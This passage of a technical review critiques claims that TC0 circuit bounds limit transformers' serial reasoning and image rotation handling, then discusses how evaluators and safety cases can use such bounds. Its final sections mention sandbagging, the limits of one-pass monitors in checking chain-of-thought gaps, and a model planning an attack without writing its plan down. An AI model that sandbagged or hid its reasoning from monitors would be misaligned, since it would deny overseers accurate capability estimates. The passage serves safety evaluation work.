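In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (University of Hong Kong, 2026), Guo proposes turning impossibility results into design rules. The first rule is to check whether a task lies in TC0 and, if it does not, to pass it to a planner, a database or a chain of thought. Guo calls doing such a task in one pass "provably impossible, regardless of parameter count". The examples are evaluating Boolean formulas, deciding whether a network is connected, and recognising arbitrary context-free languages.

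The TC0 upper bound behind this rule is a theorem at log precision, but the impossibility claim also depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, an assumption the thesis does not state at that point. The rule also ignores input length. A model can decide connectivity for small networks in one pass, so an engineer who followed the rule would sometimes call a planner unnecessarily.

The main claim in Guo's thesis is that even when a model writes out its steps, its accuracy collapses beyond a certain number of them, the "deterministic horizon", and that no amount of training can prevent this. For a model with L layers and vectors of size d, Guo estimates the horizon as 2.74 × ln L × √(ln d), which gives about 27 steps for 32 layers and vectors of size 4,096.

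This formula is, as Guo acknowledges, a fit to measurements of 12 models on addition, proof checking and grid navigation. The accompanying theorem gives only an upper limit, which grows in proportion to L, whereas the fitted formula grows with the logarithm of L. Guo derives that limit by assuming that certain errors inside the attention layers are roughly independent, that higher-order effects are negligible, and that every layer amplifies errors equally. The square root depends on a further unproved hypothesis about how sparsely models encode information.

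In Guo's derivation, the horizon is proportional to (1/ε) × ln(1/(2ε)), where ε is the initial error rate per step. Training can reduce ε, so it does not follow that training cannot move the horizon. Cutting ε from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent would make the horizon about 18 times longer if nothing else changed.

Experiments also contradict the claim. Guo's formula gives a four-layer transformer a horizon of about 11 steps, even with vectors of size 4,096, but four-layer transformers in experiments by He and colleagues wrote out products of 128 elements of A5 with perfect accuracy.

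In Guo's one supporting experiment, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 worked solutions recovered only 3.2 percentage points of the accuracy lost beyond the horizon. This is evidence about only one training method, and the theorem permits far more. At twice the horizon, it allows at least half of the accuracy the model had at the horizon, plus a term whose size the thesis does not specify.

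The thesis's limit on planning is similarly loose. For a puzzle with four blocks, it allows plans of up to 89 steps, but the models managed fewer than two. Guo therefore treats it as a guide to how planning ability scales. A limit of 89 steps can't show that a model is unable to make a five-step plan.

### A claimed limit on seeing rotations

Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, apply the bound to vision transformers, which turn an image into a vector. They require that rotating the pictured object should multiply its vector by a matrix that depends only on the rotation. The rotations of an object in space include a copy of A5, so they conclude that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no vision transformer of fixed depth can produce such vectors in one pass.

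Their first step, that the vision transformer lies in TC0, applies known theorems. They then argue that an encoder with these vectors would solve the A5 word problem, because the final image results from a list of N rotations. This step fails because the encoder receives only the final image, not the list, and that image is the same size whether the object has turned once or a million times.

Suppose the images show one object in the 60 orientations that A5 allows. An encoder could meet the definition at constant depth by recognising each image and looking up its vector in a table with 60 entries. To solve a word problem with this encoder, someone would first have to multiply the listed rotations together to produce the final image.

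The rotations in their experiments also don't generate A5, although the paper states that they do. The experiments use turns of 30 degrees about three perpendicular axes, so every entry in the rotation matrices and their products has the form a + b√3, with a and b rational. A5 contains a fifth of a turn, whose matrix has diagonal entries that add up to (1 + √5)/2, which is not of that form. The turns generate an infinite non-solvable group, but the paper's theorem is about groups with a finite non-solvable subgroup.

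In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues instead took trained encoders and, for each rotation, fitted a linear map from the vector before a turn to the vector after it. They then applied these maps up to 20 times in a row. Errors were much larger for rotations in space than for movements within the image plane.

However, the maps fitted poorly even after a single turn. For one encoder, a linear map explained 32 per cent of the variation after a 30-degree turn that brought hidden parts of the object into view, but 79 per cent after a ten-pixel shift. Non-solvability cannot explain the poor fit, because a single turn involves no sequence of rotations to multiply, and repeated turns about one axis commute.

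Adding layers barely reduced the error, which after 20 turns was 0.88 for a 12-layer vision transformer and 0.86 for a 32-layer one, where 1 means no better than always predicting the average vector. Lyu and colleagues count this as support for their theorem. But transformers trained directly on A5 could handle longer lists when they had more layers, so if too little depth were the problem here, the 32-layer model should have done clearly better. The results show that these encoders' vectors do not change in a simple way when an object rotates, which is useful to know when building a robot.

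### Where the theory helps an evaluator

**Choosing test items.** An evaluator can use the theory to identify tasks that look serial but have a shallow solution, such as tracking swaps among four variables. A test with five variables and a random even rearrangement on each line has the same accuracy ceiling as A5. The evaluator can add controls in the same format based on the solvable groups Z60 and A4 × Z5. If a model fails all three tests, as the Qwen3 models did, the format or the training is a more likely cause than a lack of depth.

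If TC0 and NC1 differ, accuracy on random A5 lists must eventually fall to chance as the lists get longer, for any transformer of fixed depth that answers in one pass. The theory doesn't predict at what length this happens, so an evaluator should test several lengths and report the accuracy at each. The decline alone doesn't show that depth is the cause, because small transformers also got worse on longer lists for solvable groups.

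**Rejecting claims that are too general.** If a vendor says that its fixed-depth transformer can track any sequence of changes, of any length, in one pass, an evaluator can reject the claim without a test, provided the standard conjecture holds. The same reasoning applies to monitors. A safety case should not assume that a one-pass grader can check the gap when a chain of thought skips over serial work, because, as He and colleagues point out, it cannot do so in general.

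**Knowing when to start again.** Some changes to a system leave the TC0 bound in place, while others remove it:

| Change | Does the TC0 bound still apply? |
|---|---|
| further training | yes |
| more layers, or a higher fixed number of loops | yes |
| longer prompts or more filler tokens | yes, if their number grows as a power of n |
| DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues | no, unless TC0 = NC1 |
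| loops that share an attention cache | the proofs do not cover it |
| vectors fed back as input, with more steps for longer inputs | the proofs do not cover it |
| unreadable memory that builds up over many queries | the proofs do not cover it |

Any of these changes can make earlier test results out of date, even if the bound still holds. Memory is easy to overlook because each query may look harmless on its own.

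### Should a safety case include the bound?

The best reason to include the bound is that it covers every set of weights, so sandbagging cannot undermine it. It also gives a reason to expect some failures to persist on longer inputs, and a developer who uses it has to state which design features the argument depends on.

The main reason to leave the theorem out is that readers would draw a conclusion it doesn't support. A regulator who reads that a theorem limits what a model can do in one pass may conclude that the model cannot plan an attack without writing its plan down. The theorem doesn't imply this for any prompt the model can accept. Presenting the theorem next to weak test results could make those results look stronger than they are.

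The bound also can't make up for a narrowing safety margin. GPT-6 Astra does much better without a chain of thought than GPT-5.5. If both are fixed-depth transformers, the same TC0 upper bound applies to both, so an evaluator who relied on it would have had no warning of the improvement.

A developer can avoid these problems by using the bound to define when the tests remain valid, rather than as evidence of inability. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, it would fit among the defeaters. The developer could state in the safety case that the tests cover a transformer with a given number of layers and loops, no unreadable memory and a maximum prompt length, and that changing any of these requires new tests. The claim that the model cannot do a dangerous task without its chain of thought would then rest on those tests, which would include filler tokens and fine-tuning.
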